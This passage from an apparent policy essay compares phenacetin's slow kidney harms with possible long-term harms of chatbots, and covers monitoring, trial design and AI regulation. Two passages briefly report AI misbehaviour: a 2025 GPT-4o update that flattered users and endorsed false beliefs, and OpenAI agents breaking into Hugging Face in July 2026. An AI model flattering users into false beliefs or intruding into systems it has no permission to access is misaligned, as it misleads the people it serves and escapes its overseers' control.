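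Williams and Scurrell also warn against confusing the effects of age with those of generation. If 16-year-olds in 2026 depend on chatbots more than 40-year-olds do, they may grow out of it, or they may keep the habit for life because they grew up with chatbots. Following one group cannot settle this, so researchers would need to recruit new 16-year-olds every few years and compare each group with earlier ones at the same age.

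#### Testing clinical AI and the people who use it

In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) propose that hospitals replace occasional manual checks of medical AI with formal tests. They cite a review that found only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for surveillance after release. Their proposal covers models that predict things such as disease risk, but not chatbots.

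A hospital would first test whether its patients or their data had changed since the model's release, and then whether the model's performance had fallen. If M₀ is performance before release, M₁ is performance now and τ is the largest acceptable fall, the hospital tests whether

M₀ − M₁ > τ

Comparing an AI system's current performance with a fixed starting point helps reveal slow decline. Suppose accuracy falls by 0.3 percentage points a month. If a hospital compares each month only with the month before and tolerates a fall of one point, it will never detect a problem, although accuracy will have fallen by almost 11 points after three years. Dolin and colleagues still list gradual decline as an unsolved problem, particularly in small groups of patients. To measure accuracy, hospitals need the correct diagnosis, which is often expensive to obtain or arrives late.

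These tests were proposed for checking the software, but a hospital could also use them to check its doctors by letting M stand for the doctors' performance without AI. To detect a fall in the polyp or adenoma detection rate from 28% to 22%, the hospital would need about 810 unaided colonoscopies from before the software arrived and another 810 from afterwards. One doctor might need years to do that many, so the hospital would have to pool results from several doctors. It would also have to withhold the software from hundreds of patients who might benefit from it.

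Hospitals may be able to avoid this problem with X-rays and other scans by having the doctor record a finding before the software shows its own, and then use both to decide. Every patient would still benefit from the AI, and the hospital would build a long record of how well its doctors read scans unaided. Reading scans alone first would also give the doctors practice, so their skills might decline less than at a hospital that shows the AI's answer immediately. This would be good for patients, but researchers could learn less about other hospitals from the results.

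### Staged releases and holdout groups

AI companies could also run longer and larger randomised trials than drug regulators usually see. Once a drug is on sale, few patients will accept a placebo for five years, and any doctor can prescribe them the drug. A company that runs a chatbot controls which version each account receives, so it can assign people at random and keep them in their groups for as long as is ethical.

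In a *staged release*, all users eventually get a new feature, but the order is random. Suppose half the users get a chatbot with long-term memory in January and the other half get it in July. For six months the company can compare the two groups fairly. After that both groups have the feature, and five years later their exposure differs by only about a tenth. Staged releases are therefore good for finding harms that begin early, including some that would otherwise take years to notice, like the heart attacks from rofecoxib. They are of little use for finding harms that appear only after years of exposure.

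A *holdout group* is a set of users who still don't get a feature after everyone else has it. For ChatGPT, a group of 19,800 would be about one user in 60,000. The company would also have to invite a random sample of ordinary users to answer the same surveys or take the same tests, because it cannot tell from its logs whether someone has become lonelier or less able to write without help.

A holdout group would show the effect of one feature or version, but not a harm that every version causes. People in that group could also get a similar feature from a competitor. The company should still analyse everyone in their randomly assigned group, because those who switch may differ from those who stay. This would make any real effect look smaller, but it would keep the comparison fair.

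Whether a company can ethically withhold a change from some users depends on the change. It would be wrong to leave people for years with a model that handles suicidal conversations badly once a safer one exists, and old software may also have security faults. Withholding is much easier to justify for features whose long-term effects nobody knows, such as memory, a warmer personality or messages that the chatbot sends first. Neither group is then clearly worse off, and people without the feature may turn out to be better off.

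Participants should know that they are in a long-term study and be free to leave, and children would also need their parents' consent. The Basel team's silence about painkillers is a poor example to follow, even though it probably improved the data. An independent board should see the results as they arrive and be able to end the study. APPROVe's outside safety board recommended ending that trial in 2004, but the trial had no formal rule for when to stop. A study meant to last five years or more should set one in advance, with a threshold that accounts for repeated looks at the data.

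A company has to create a holdout group before it gives the feature to everyone. It could later remove the feature from a random group, but those people would already have been exposed.

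## Proving cause after a long delay

If nobody sets up a comparison before a product spreads, investigators have to work out its effects afterwards from memories, medical records and whatever changes in the meantime. Kidney specialists did this with painkillers for decades. By the 1970s they widely blamed phenacetin mixtures for destroying kidneys, but the mixtures also contained other drugs, and paracetamol was replacing phenacetin in many of them. Researchers could not agree on whether the new mixtures were safe.

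### Two studies with different answers

*Analgesic use and chronic renal disease* (Sandler, Smith and colleagues, 1989), a case-control study in North Carolina, compared the past painkiller use of 554 adults who had newly diagnosed kidney disease with that of 516 similar people from the same area. The odds of kidney disease were 2.79 times as high among daily users as among people who seldom took painkillers (95% confidence interval 1.85 to 4.21). If the painkillers caused all of that difference, they accounted for nearly two thirds of the kidney disease among daily users.

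Those painkillers included phenacetin, so the figure could not show whether the others were dangerous. Van der Woude, Heinemann and colleagues avoided this problem in *Analgesics use and ESRD in younger age* (2007) by studying people under 50 and excluding anyone who might ever have taken phenacetin. They compared 907 people who had started dialysis in Germany or Austria between 2001 and 2004 with 3,622 neighbours matched by age and sex.

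| Lifetime use of painkillers | Patients | Controls | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than one tablet a month | 546 | 2,030 | 1 (comparison group) |
| Under 217 g | 213 | 1,067 | 0.75 (0.63 to 0.90) |
| 217 g or more | 148 | 525 | 1.02 (0.81 to 1.28) |
| More than 3 kg (also counted in the row above) | 19 | 11 | 6.02 (2.83 to 12.81) |

High use made no detectable difference, except among a few extreme users. But "high" started at 217 g, about 430 tablets of 500 mg, which a person could reach in 20 years by taking fewer than two a month. The Basel patients of the 1950s had taken at least 2.5 kg of phenacetin. The ratio of 1.02 is good evidence that ordinary use is safe, but we can learn little from it about the heavy use that had destroyed kidneys in Basel. Only 7 patients and 17 controls had taken between 2 and 3 kg, too few to rule out even a threefold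 risk.

The ratio of 0.75 for lighter users is also a little odd, because painkillers probably don't protect kidneys. Some bias may have made the drugs look safer than they are. For example, people with known kidney trouble might have avoided painkillers on their doctors' advice. If the same bias affected the heavier users equally, their true ratio would be about 1.02/0.75, or 1.36.

Phenacetin alone does not explain why the two studies disagreed. *Acetaminophen, Aspirin, and Chronic Renal Failure*, a Johns Hopkins Arthritis Center summary of a Swedish study, reports that regular use of either aspirin or paracetamol alone was associated with 2.5 times the risk of kidney failure, and that the risk rose with lifetime dose. According to van der Woude and colleagues, the Swedish researchers did not rule out that kidney disease had led people to take the drugs.

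### Painkillers taken because of the illness

Suppose painkillers are harmless and 10% of healthy people take them every day. If the headaches and other pains of early kidney disease raise that share to 24%, the odds ratio is

(0.24/0.76) / (0.10/0.90) ≈ 2.8

which is almost exactly what Sandler and colleagues found. Reverse causation alone could therefore produce their result, although nobody knows how much of it came from this.

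Doctors' advice can also link a drug to a disease it doesn't cause. *Non-phenacetin analgesics and analgesic nephropathy* (Michielsen, Heinemann and colleagues, 2009) points out that experts recommend paracetamol as the preferred painkiller for kidney patients. Paracetamol use would then be more common among people with kidney disease even if the drug had no effect on the kidneys, which is an example of confounding by indication.

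To reduce reverse causation, van der Woude and colleagues ignored everything the patients had taken in the five years before dialysis, and everything their controls had taken in the same period. Heinemann and colleagues, who published the study plan in advance, estimated that the kidneys take five to ten years to fail once the disease begins. They also defined a ten-year gap, which might have suited the biology better, but expected it to leave too few users to analyse. The five-year gap may not have removed all reverse causation, but any that remained would have made painkillers look more dangerous, so it can't explain why ordinary users showed no extra risk.

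Individual totals depended heavily on whether the count included painkillers taken in the last five years before dialysis. Of the 22 patients with the highest use, 6 had taken more than 6 kg when Michielsen and colleagues left those years out, and 13 had when they counted everything up to the start of dialysis.

Ignoring recent use can also make a real harm easier to see. IARC's *Phenacetin* (2012) includes a study of women in New South Wales with cancer of the renal pelvis, where urine collects in the kidney. Women who had taken phenacetin mixtures had 2.4 times the usual risk when the researchers counted all use, and 4.1 times when they left out use in the last five years. Tablets taken after a tumour had begun could not have caused it, so counting them probably made the link look weaker.

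### Memory, and who agrees to an interview

People with a serious illness often search their past for a cause, and their doctors have already asked them what they took. Suppose 10% of patients and 10% of healthy people were once heavy users of a drug, but 90% of the heavy users who are ill remember it and only 60% of the healthy ones do. Researchers would record heavy use in 9% of patients and 6% of healthy people, an odds ratio of about 1.55, even though the drug is harmless.

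Sandler and colleagues interviewed patients, or sometimes people answering for them, by telephone. The German and Austrian team interviewed everyone in person and showed them colour photographs of painkillers sold since the 1950s, mixed with photographs of other common drugs. Its invitation letter asked about chemicals and health without mentioning painkillers. The team also grouped people who took less than a tablet a month with those who took none, since healthy people might forget such light use. These steps probably reduced errors in recall, but nobody could check the answers against a record.

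Refusals could also distort the result. Of 6,236 eligible controls, 2,344 did not give an interview. Van der Woude and colleagues suspect that heavy users in poor health were less willing to take part, which would have left too few of them among the controls. If the study had included ten more controls who had taken over 3 kg, the unadjusted odds ratio for that group would have fallen from 6.4 to 3.4.

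### The heaviest users

The advisory committee asked Michielsen to review the records of 22 patients who had taken more than 2.5 kg. On average they had taken 7.8 kg over 21.5 years, well within the range that had destroyed kidneys when the tablets contained phenacetin. None of their doctors had diagnosed analgesic nephropathy. Seven patients had kidney disease from diabetes, and three had polycystic kidneys, an inherited condition.

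These diagnoses are fairly strong evidence against a new epidemic of the old disease, but they leave gaps. The cause was unclear in five patients, and for one of them, a woman of 46 with small, bumpy kidneys, the reviewers could neither confirm nor exclude damage from painkillers. Only ten of the 22 had used mixtures regularly, which is a small group for judging whether mixtures are dangerous. Painkillers might also have sped up kidney failure that began for another reason.

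Van der Woude and colleagues gave a weaker argument. They looked at seven conditions connected with kidney failure, including diabetes and high blood pressure. Of the 22 patients, 16 had at least three of these conditions, while none of the 19 heavy users in the control group did. But people with failed kidneys would have more of these conditions even if painkillers had caused the failure, because kidney disease itself was on the list and can cause high blood pressure.

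### A study run with regulators and industry

The study grew out of a committee that the drug regulators of Germany, Austria and Switzerland had chosen jointly with the pharmaceutical industry. *Relationship between nonphenacetin combined analgesics and nephropathy*, by Feinstein, Heinemann and colleagues, reported the committee's view that the evidence against the newer mixtures was inconclusive and that more was needed. Several committee members then worked on the new study. Six drug companies funded it with an unconditional grant, and Michielsen, who had argued in print since the 1990s that phenacetin alone was to blame, reviewed the heaviest users.

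None of this shows that the result is wrong. The regulators approved the protocol and the investigators published it, which limited how far anyone could shape the analysis to suit the sponsors. But the advisers later looked at the controls' answers and replaced the original definition of substantial use with the top third of users. Although they could not have told from the controls' data alone which definition would favour painkillers, the change is why "high use" began at only 217 g.

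A study of chatbots would probably need a similar partnership, because the companies hold the usage records. Settling on a definition of heavy use before anyone sees the data would be an easy precaution.

### After phenacetin left the shops

Mihatsch and colleagues studied what happened to the disease when phenacetin disappeared. Switzerland banned it from painkiller mixtures in 1981, and the last products containing it left the shops by the end of 1983. Mixtures with paracetamol stayed popular, so the disease should have persisted if those were equally harmful.

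The pathologists examined 616 consecutive adult autopsies in Basel between November 2000 and February 2002 and found one case of classic analgesic nephropathy, or 0.2%. In 1980 the rate was about 3%, which would have meant 18 or 19 cases. Chance can't explain the difference, because even if the true rate had been as high as 0.9%, the upper limit consistent with one case, it would still have fallen a lot. The one patient had received a kidney transplant 14 years before she died, so her own kidneys had failed soon after the ban.

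The pathologists' definition of the disease made the argument partly circular. They required capillary sclerosis, which they regarded as specific to phenacetin. They would therefore have excluded any patients in whom paracetamol mixtures had killed the papillae in some other way, as well as old cases in which the sclerosis had healed. But they also looked for dead papillae, and found complete necrosis in only five other patients, whose kidneys were infected, obstructed or completely shrunken. Even if painkillers had caused all six cases, the rate would be about 1%.

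It is harder to tell whether people still took the mixtures as heavily as before. A mixture can stay popular while fewer people take ten doses a day, and the warnings about phenacetin might have discouraged heavy use of every brand. Mihatsch and colleagues had no measure of how many heavy users remained, so part of the decline may have come from lighter use.

In 1981, Mihatsch had suspected paracetamol and thought that banning phenacetin was not enough. The autopsies changed his mind, so his expectations are less likely to have shaped his findings.

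#### The Belgian objection

Marc De Broe and Monique Elseviers, kidney researchers in Antwerp, thought the danger came from combining two painkillers with caffeine or codeine, which encouraged people to keep taking them. *Analgesic nephropathy*, a 1996 statement they wrote with colleagues, said that doctors had seen the same damage in patients who took mixtures that had never contained phenacetin. Mihatsch was then one of the signatories. The statement also reported that 219 of 226 patients with the disease had mainly abused mixtures. That figure cannot show which ingredient caused the damage, because the old phenacetin products were mixtures too.

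Elseviers and DeBroe (1995), in *A long-term prospective controlled study of analgesic abuse in Belgium*, followed 200 heavy users and 200 matched controls for seven years, with yearly examinations at home. The 1996 statement ranks this study and the Basel cohort as the strongest proof that painkillers damage kidneys. But phenacetin was still on sale in Belgium in the 1980s, and many of these users could have taken it before the study began. Patients might forget what a tablet contained twenty years earlier, or be ashamed to admit taking it.

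Their other argument was that the disease had hardly declined in Belgium. Elseviers and De Broe (1994), in *Analgesic nephropathy in Belgium*, found it in 15.6% of dialysis patients in 1990, only slightly less than in 1979 and 1984, although phenacetin was disappearing from the market. But this figure includes people whose kidneys had failed years before. Suppose a drug causes kidney failure in 100 people a year and each lives for eight years on dialysis, so that there are 800 such patients at any time. If new cases suddenly halve, there are still 650 patients three years later, a fall of less than a fifth. Counting only new patients shows the change much sooner. In a 1998 letter, Michielsen and De Schepper replied that new Belgian cases had peaked in 1976, long before sales of the other mixtures fell.

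The disagreement continued after the German and Austrian results. *Over-the-counter analgesic use* (2009) still attributes the disease to mixtures of at least two painkillers with caffeine or another habit-forming drug, and predicts that the disease will remain a problem as long as shops sell these mixtures.

#### Comparing countries

Countries restricted phenacetin at different times, which might seem to offer a good test.

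| Country | Restriction on phenacetin | Course of the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Over-the-counter sales banned in 1961 | Had fallen steeply by 1980 |
| Australia | Mixtures with phenacetin banned in 1977 | From about 20% of new kidney-failure patients in 1980 to 5% in 1997 |
| Switzerland | Banned from mixtures in 1981 | From 28% of patients in 1981 to 12% in 1990 |
| Denmark | Banned in 1985 | Had begun to fall by 1980 |
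| Belgium | Banned in 1987 | New cases peaked in 1976 |

The Australian figure for 1997 comes from ANZDATA (1999), the kidney registry for Australia and New Zealand. Brunner and Selwood (1994) give the Swiss figures in *End-stage renal failure due to analgesic nephropathy*.

In Denmark and Belgium the disease started to decline before phenacetin was banned. Phenacetin could still be the cause, because manufacturers in several countries had removed it from many products well before the law required them to. The date of a ban is therefore a poor measure of when people stopped taking the drug, and sales would be a better one.

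In *Impact of legislative measures on the sales of analgesics* (1995), Noels, Elseviers and de Broe compared France, Sweden and Belgium and credited laws that kept painkiller mixtures off the shelves. But a law that removes all the mixtures also removes the phenacetin in them, so its success cannot show whether the phenacetin or the mixture itself was harmful.

*Trends of analgesic nephropathy in two high-endemic regions with different legislation* (Michielsen and De Schepper, 2001) provides a better comparison, between New South Wales and Flanders, in northern Belgium. New South Wales banned phenacetin and, two years later, all combined painkillers. That gap is too short to separate the effects of the two bans on a disease that takes a decade to develop. Flanders banned only phenacetin. Michielsen and De Schepper found similar trends in both regions, including among people aged 45 to 54.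 If the other mixtures had been a major cause, the disease should have lasted longer in Flanders. A comparison of two regions can't rule out a small contribution from those mixtures, since other differences between the regions could have hidden it.

On balance, this evidence suggests that phenacetin caused nearly all of the classic disease. It seems less certain that taking several kilograms of the newer mixtures is harmless, because so few people in the studies had taken that much.

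### Who turns to AI, and why

Case-control studies could work well for rare harms from AI. To study delusions, researchers could recruit 500 people who had recently developed them and compare their chatbot use with that of 2,000 neighbours. This would be much cheaper than following a million users. With permission to use company logs, the researchers would not have to rely on anyone's memory.

Researchers could not tell from logs why a person had started using a chatbot. Parikh and colleagues warn that teenagers prone to depression may seek out chatbots for support, and lonely adults may do the same. Researchers could exclude use just before diagnosis, as the painkiller study did, but ChatGPT is only about four years old. Excluding one year would leave at most about three years of use to study, and excluding five would leave none.

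Early difficulty can likewise lead people to rely on AI at school or work. Suppose a chatbot has no effect on learning, but pupils who already struggle use it more. Suppose also that 40% of struggling pupils and 10% of the others fail an exam, whether or not they use the chatbot.

| | Heavy chatbot users | Other pupils |
|---|---|---|
| Struggling at the start | 48 of 120 fail | 32 of 80 fail |
| Not struggling at the start | 16 of 160 fail | 64 of 640 fail |
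| Total | 64 of 280 fail (23%) | 96 of 720 fail (13%) |

Pupils who use the chatbot heavily fail 1.7 times as often, even though the chatbot has had no effect on them. Comparing pupils of similar earlier ability removes the false effect, but this requires test results from before they started using the chatbot, which schools usually have. Few people have a record of how lonely they were before they started using a chatbot, and an employer may have no record of how well its staff wrote or programmed without help.

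### When one person's use affects another

Phenacetin harmed only the people who took it, but one person's use of AI can affect others. *Interference* occurs when one person's exposure changes another person's outcome, and it can make the results of even a randomised trial misleading.

Suppose every pupil in a school spends ten hours a week with friends. Researchers give a companion chatbot to a random half, so each pupil has five hours with friends who get it and five with friends who don't. Chatbot users skip one in five of their meetings, chosen at random, to stay at home and talk to the chatbot. A meeting between two users goes ahead only if neither skips it, which happens 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time.

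| | Hours a week with friends |
|---|---|
| Nobody has the chatbot | 10 |
| Users, when half the school has it | (5 × 0.64) + (5 × 0.8) = 7.2 |
| Non-users, when half the school has it | (5 × 0.8) + 5 = 9 |
| Everyone has the chatbot | 10 × 0.64 = 6.4 |

The trial would show a loss of 1.8 hours, the gap between users and non-users. If everyone had the chatbot, the loss would be twice that, 3.6 hours. The non-users are a flawed comparison group because the chatbot has also caused them to lose an hour a week, even though they never used it.

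Interference can also make AI look more helpful than it is. If 50 people apply for 10 interviews and the 25 who use AI get 7 of them, AI seems to more than double an applicant's chances. But if all 50 use it, there are still only 10 interviews, so the average applicant's chance is still 1 in 5.

Researchers can reduce the problem by assigning the chatbot by school instead of by pupil. In the example, they would find the full loss of 3.6 hours. They would need many schools, and pupils with friends at other schools would still spread some of the effect between them. For harms such as opinions becoming more uniform, there may be no unexposed group left.

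### Rollbacks, retired models and school bans

Nobody has withdrawn chatbots from a whole country the way governments withdrew phenacetin. Smaller withdrawals do happen, and each could answer a different question.

OpenAI rolled back its flattering update to GPT-4o in 2025 after users had used it for about a week. The company could have compared conversations before, during and after the update to see how often the chatbot endorsed false beliefs and how users responded. To look for lasting effects, it could have compared people who used ChatGPT heavily that week with people with similar habits who happened to be away. But we can learn hardly anything from one week about a harm that takes years. OpenAI also went back to an earlier version of the same chatbot, so the comparison is between more and less flattery, with no period free of AI.

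Retiring a model is a bit like the change in Basel, where people kept taking mixtures after one ingredient had been replaced. If users chat as much as before but become less lonely than similar people who had already switched, the old model was probably part of the problem. If nothing changes, the old model may have been harmless, or its replacement may do the same harm. The comparison is less precise than the one in Basel because a new model differs from the old one in many ways. Some users may also be upset at losing a familiar companion, so distress in the first weeks would not prove that the old model had been good for them.

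School bans come closer to removing AI itself. In September 2026, New York City announced a ban on student use of generative AI in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, as Education Week reported that month. New York allows a better comparison because its ban doesn't cover high schools. Researchers could check whether scores on tests taken without AI changed more in the last year of middle school than in the first year of high school, using earlier scores to adjust for differences between the age groups. In Los Angeles, they would have to compare the district with others and could not easily separate the effect of the moratorium from the effects of other changes there that year.

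Pupils can still use chatbots at home, so the bans may not reduce their total use much. Suppose heavy use lowers a pupil's score by 0.2 standard deviations, and a ban cuts the share of heavy users from 50% to 40%. The average score would then rise by only 0.02 standard deviations. New York has enough pupils for a study to detect that change, but a new curriculum could easily produce one as large. Surveys of pupils' chatbot use at home would be essential, because without them a ban that didn't change pupils' habits could look like evidence that AI is harmless.

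### When stopping does not undo the harm

All of these withdrawals are better at detecting effects that go away than permanent ones, such as the dead kidney papillae that phenacetin users did not regain after they stopped taking the drug. If people improve after losing access to AI, it was probably affecting them. If they do not improve, we cannot tell from that result alone whether the harm is permanent or AI never harmed them.

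A trial that takes AI away can also underestimate harm if people recover only partly. If years of AI assistance lowered a doctor's unaided detection rate from 28% to 22%, and a month without the software brought it back to 24%, a trial that measured only the recovery would show a loss of two percentage points instead of six. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues found that two weeks without AI made people slightly less lonely, but this measures only the part of any effect that two weeks can reverse.

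To find lasting harm, researchers need to compare people who were exposed with people who never were, and after a ban the unexposed are mostly young. Brunner and Selwood reported that in Switzerland, the rate at which people under 55 started treatment for kidney failure from painkillers fell by more than two thirds between 1981 and 1990. Older people had taken phenacetin for years before it disappeared. Chang, Mathew and McDonald (2008), in *Analgesic nephropathy and renal replacement therapy in Australia*, found the same age difference in registry data up to 2005. The disease declined earlier and faster in patients under 55, but nearly three decades after the ban it was still becoming more common among patients aged 75 to 84 on dialysis or with transplants.

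If New York keeps its ban, the pupils now starting school will be the most informative to study. Researchers could test them without AI in 2032 and compare them with pupils of the same age elsewhere who had used it throughout. To make that comparison, they would need to know when each child first used a chatbot, at home as well as at school.

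## From warning to action: who must look and who can intervene

Doctors in Basel had strong evidence against phenacetin by 1957, yet Switzerland took another 24 years to ban the drug from painkiller mixtures. A warning leads to action only if someone has the power to restrict the product and is willing to use that power on the evidence available. Drug regulators now have a good deal of that power, but AI regulators have much less, and most of what they have concerns sudden harms.

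### How long it took to withdraw painkillers

*Post-marketing withdrawal of analgesic medications because of adverse drug reactions*, by Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, covers 47 painkillers that companies or regulators took off the market between 1965 and 2011 because of suspected harm. For each drug, it gives the dates of the launch, the first published report of the harm and the first withdrawal in any country. Their earlier paper, *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (2016), did the same for medicines of every kind.

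| Median delay | 47 painkillers | 462 medicines | Medicines launched after 1960 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch to first report of harm | 3 years | 8 years | 4 years |
| First report to first withdrawal | 3 years | 6 years | 3 years |
| Launch to first withdrawal | 7 years | 18 years | 10 years |

(Each row is a separate median, so the first two rows need not add up to the third.)

The delay between the first report of harm from a painkiller and its first withdrawal ranged from less than a year to 47 years. In the larger review, when a medicine's harms came to light sooner after launch, regulators and companies did not withdraw it any sooner after the first report. Earlier detection still helped, because the delay between report and withdrawal began earlier.

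Case reports were the evidence for withdrawing 42 of the 47 painkillers (89%). Randomised trials supported three withdrawals and a systematic review supported one. These figures cover only withdrawn drugs, not those whose harms nobody noticed, so they don't show that case reports are enough. Liver damage and immune reactions accounted for over half of the withdrawals, while cancer was a reason for only five and kidney damage for four.

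The review also leaves out products sold without a prescription, which is how most heavy users of phenacetin got the drug. Its figures may therefore be too optimistic for products that people use without seeing a professional, such as chatbots.

Countries often acted differently. Only 10 of the painkillers were withdrawn worldwide, and 19 were withdrawn in just one country. Nine of those 19 had been sold only in that country, so they don't show disagreement, but other cases do. For example, Europe withdrew bufexamac, an anti-inflammatory drug, in 2010 because of severe allergic reactions, while it stayed on sale in Taiwan, where nobody had reported any.

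A country's resources matter too. Among the 462 medicines, Onakpoya and colleagues found about six withdrawals per country in Europe and about one per country in Africa. Some of these drugs may never have been sold in Africa, but the researchers also cite a WHO finding that 39% of African nations lack adequate capacity to regulate medicines. A chatbot can reach all these countries on the same day, so a country with a weak regulator will depend heavily on what others find.

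### What drug makers must do after approval

A drug company's legal duties continue for as long as it sells the drug. In the European Union, each company must name a qualified person responsible for drug safety. It must also report any serious suspected reaction to regulators within 15 days, even if it has not established that the drug was the cause.

Companies must also send *periodic safety reports*. The usual European schedule is every six months for the first two years on the market, every year for the next two, and every three years after that, although regulators can change it. In each report the company estimates how many people have taken the drug, reviews new evidence from around the world and assesses whether the benefits still outweigh the risks. The report is due even if nobody has complained, so someone has to look at the overall picture on a fixed date.

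The *risk management plan* is probably the most useful of these documents for slow harms. A company writes it before a drug is approved, listing the known risks, the suspected risks and any important missing information, which often includes the effects of long-term use. The company must then explain how it will fill the gaps, for example with a cohort study. If a chatbot company had to write such a plan today, it should list the effects of five years of daily use as missing information.

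Regulators can make further studies a condition of approval or order them later, but companies do not always finish them. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, cite research on drugs the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled 26 of their 85 commitments to carry out studies. Some of the other 59 may have needed more than five years, as a proper study of a slow harm often would. But when a regulator approves a drug on the promise of a long study, people take the drug before the results are available.

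If a new risk emerges, regulators can add a warning to the drug's label, tell doctors not to give it to certain patients, write to health professionals directly, restrict who may buy or prescribe it, or withdraw it. Sweden restricted phenacetin in 1961 by ending over-the-counter sales.

Drug companies pay for their own monitoring and for most of the studies that regulators require, and their fees fund much of the regulators' work. The companies usually see the data first. Regulators can demand the data and inspect company records, while outside researchers can look up counts of reports but generally have to apply for more detail. This arrangement spares taxpayers much of the cost, but it leaves a company in charge of research that could hurt its sales.

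Carpenter and Ezell explain why companies mostly cooperate anyway. New drugs earn more than old ones, partly because of patents, and the same regulator will decide whether to approve a company's next drug. A company that hides a problem with one product therefore puts its future products at risk.

### What AI law requires in December 2026

The main AI laws would require very little if a 15-year-old gradually stopped seeing her friends during two years of using a companion bot, or if a radiologist who works with AI slowly lost the ability to read scans without it.

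| Rule | When it applies | The teenager | The radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 72: monitoring of high-risk systems | In practice, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Probably no duty | Possibly a duty to monitor |
| EU AI Act, Article 73: reports of serious incidents | In practice, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Probably no duty | Only if a patient is seriously harmed |
| EU AI Act, Article 55: the most powerful general-purpose models | Since August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 | Only if the harm became serious or very widespread | Very unlikely |
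| EU general-purpose AI code, Measure 3.5: monitoring after release | Voluntary | Only if the company treats such harm as a major risk | Very unlikely |
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | No | No |
| California's SB 243 | Since January 2026 | Reminders to take breaks, and a referral if she mentions suicide | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | From 2027 | No | No |

#### The European Union

Article 72 of the AI Act requires makers of "high-risk" AI systems to collect and analyse data on how those systems perform throughout their lifetime, and Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents to national authorities. Both articles cover only high-risk systems, so they will probably have little effect until the rules for those systems start. According to the European Parliament's timeline in *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), the rules start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as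 hiring and education, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Lawmakers postponed them partly because technical standards were late.

A companion bot is not normally a high-risk system under the Act, so neither article is likely to help the teenager. The radiologist's software probably would be high-risk, as part of a regulated medical product. But a serious incident means something like a death, serious harm to someone's health or a breach of fundamental rights, and losing a skill is none of these. If the radiologist later missed a tumour while working without the software, a patient could be seriously harmed, but the software would not have been running at the time, and it is hard to see who would think to report the harm.

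Article 72 is more promising for lost skills. It requires the company to check that its system still meets the Act's other requirements, including that people can oversee the system effectively. A radiologist who can no longer read a scan unaided can't properly check the software's answer. A regulator could therefore argue that the company should monitor the skills of the people who use its product. This is only one possible reading of the Act, and companies would probably resist it.

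Article 55 of the EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risks large enough to affect public health, safety or society across the EU. Their developers must assess and reduce these risks, and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. They can show they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which includes monitoring after release. The code focuses on dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. A widespread decline in teenagers' mental health could also qualify as a risk to public health, but the developer would be the first to decide whether to look for it.

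Under the Act, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that this threshold doesn't account for how people use the model afterwards. The amount of training is a poor guide to slow harm, though it may be a fair guide to dangerous abilities. A small model in a companion app could fall below the threshold even if a million teenagers talked to it for three hours a day.

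The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four responsibilities that the code requires companies to assign: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance. The people responsible must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. These roles are a little like the qualified person at a drug company, and they are a useful start. But nobody has told the people in these roles to measure slow harms, so they could do their jobs well for years without measuring any.

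Mengesha and colleagues identify two further gaps in the European rules. Neither the Act nor the code specifies how companies should analyse their monitoring data, so two companies could study the same problem and get results that can't be compared. Incident reports also go to different authorities, and the rules don't require anyone to combine or publish them.

Even dramatic incidents may fall outside these rules. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Herbosch (2026) concludes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the break-in was reportable under the Act, but that future incidents may not be.

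#### California and New York

SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply to a handful of companies that build the most advanced models. According to Mengesha and colleagues, these laws require reports only on catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control, and do not require the reports to be published. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. A harm spread over millions of people and many years would not meet this definition, however large the total.

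SB 243, which covers companion chatbots, comes closest to addressing slow psychological harm. Operators must have a procedure for conversations about suicide, refer users at risk to crisis services and remind minors to take breaks. As enacted, the law also requires operators to report to the state each year, starting in July 2027, how many crisis referrals they made.

Those reports will be hard to interpret, because a count of referrals doesn't show how many people use the service or how many of them were referred several times. California could make the figures much more useful by asking for the number of users, the number of people referred, and how many of those people had also been referred the year before.

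The break reminders have a different weakness. Lawmakers have mandated them without requiring anyone to find out whether they work. The teenager could dismiss a reminder every few hours for two years, and the company would still have complied with that part of the law.

### Approval before release

Some researchers and politicians want governments to approve advanced AI models before release, as the FDA does with drugs. Carpenter and Ezell define *approval regulation* as a system in which a company must test its product, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. They think that a simple version would fit frontier AI poorly, for several reasons:

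- A drug is a particular molecule, but it is unclear when a modified AI model counts as a new product. A customer can retrain a model or connect it to new tools after the regulator has approved it.
- Drug regulators know where to look for most risks, such as the liver, and have standard ways of measuring them. The risks of AI are less well understood, and some may be ones that nobody has imagined.
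- Regulators can easily see that a drug trial is taking place. An AI company can test a model privately, and a small developer might release one without telling anybody.
- Doctors, insurers and courts help to control how people use drugs. AI has few comparable institutions.

Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of an approval system for AI, and note that the FDA's took most of a century to develop. A 1906 law let the US government inspect drugs and remove them from sale. Regulators gained the power to review new drugs before sale only in the 1930s, and companies did not have to prove that their drugs worked until 1962. AI regulators could likewise start with weaker powers and learn which tests are informative.

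Their argument mainly concerns catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. The problem with slow harms is simpler. Any reasonable test before release would be too short to reveal them, as drug trials usually are.

An approval system could still help indirectly. AI companies release new models much more often than drug companies release new drugs, so they would need the regulator's approval several times a year. The regulator could refuse to approve the next model until the company handed over the data on the last one. Without that leverage, regulators would have to rely on fines, lawsuits or the power to remove a product.

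### Recalls for companion bots

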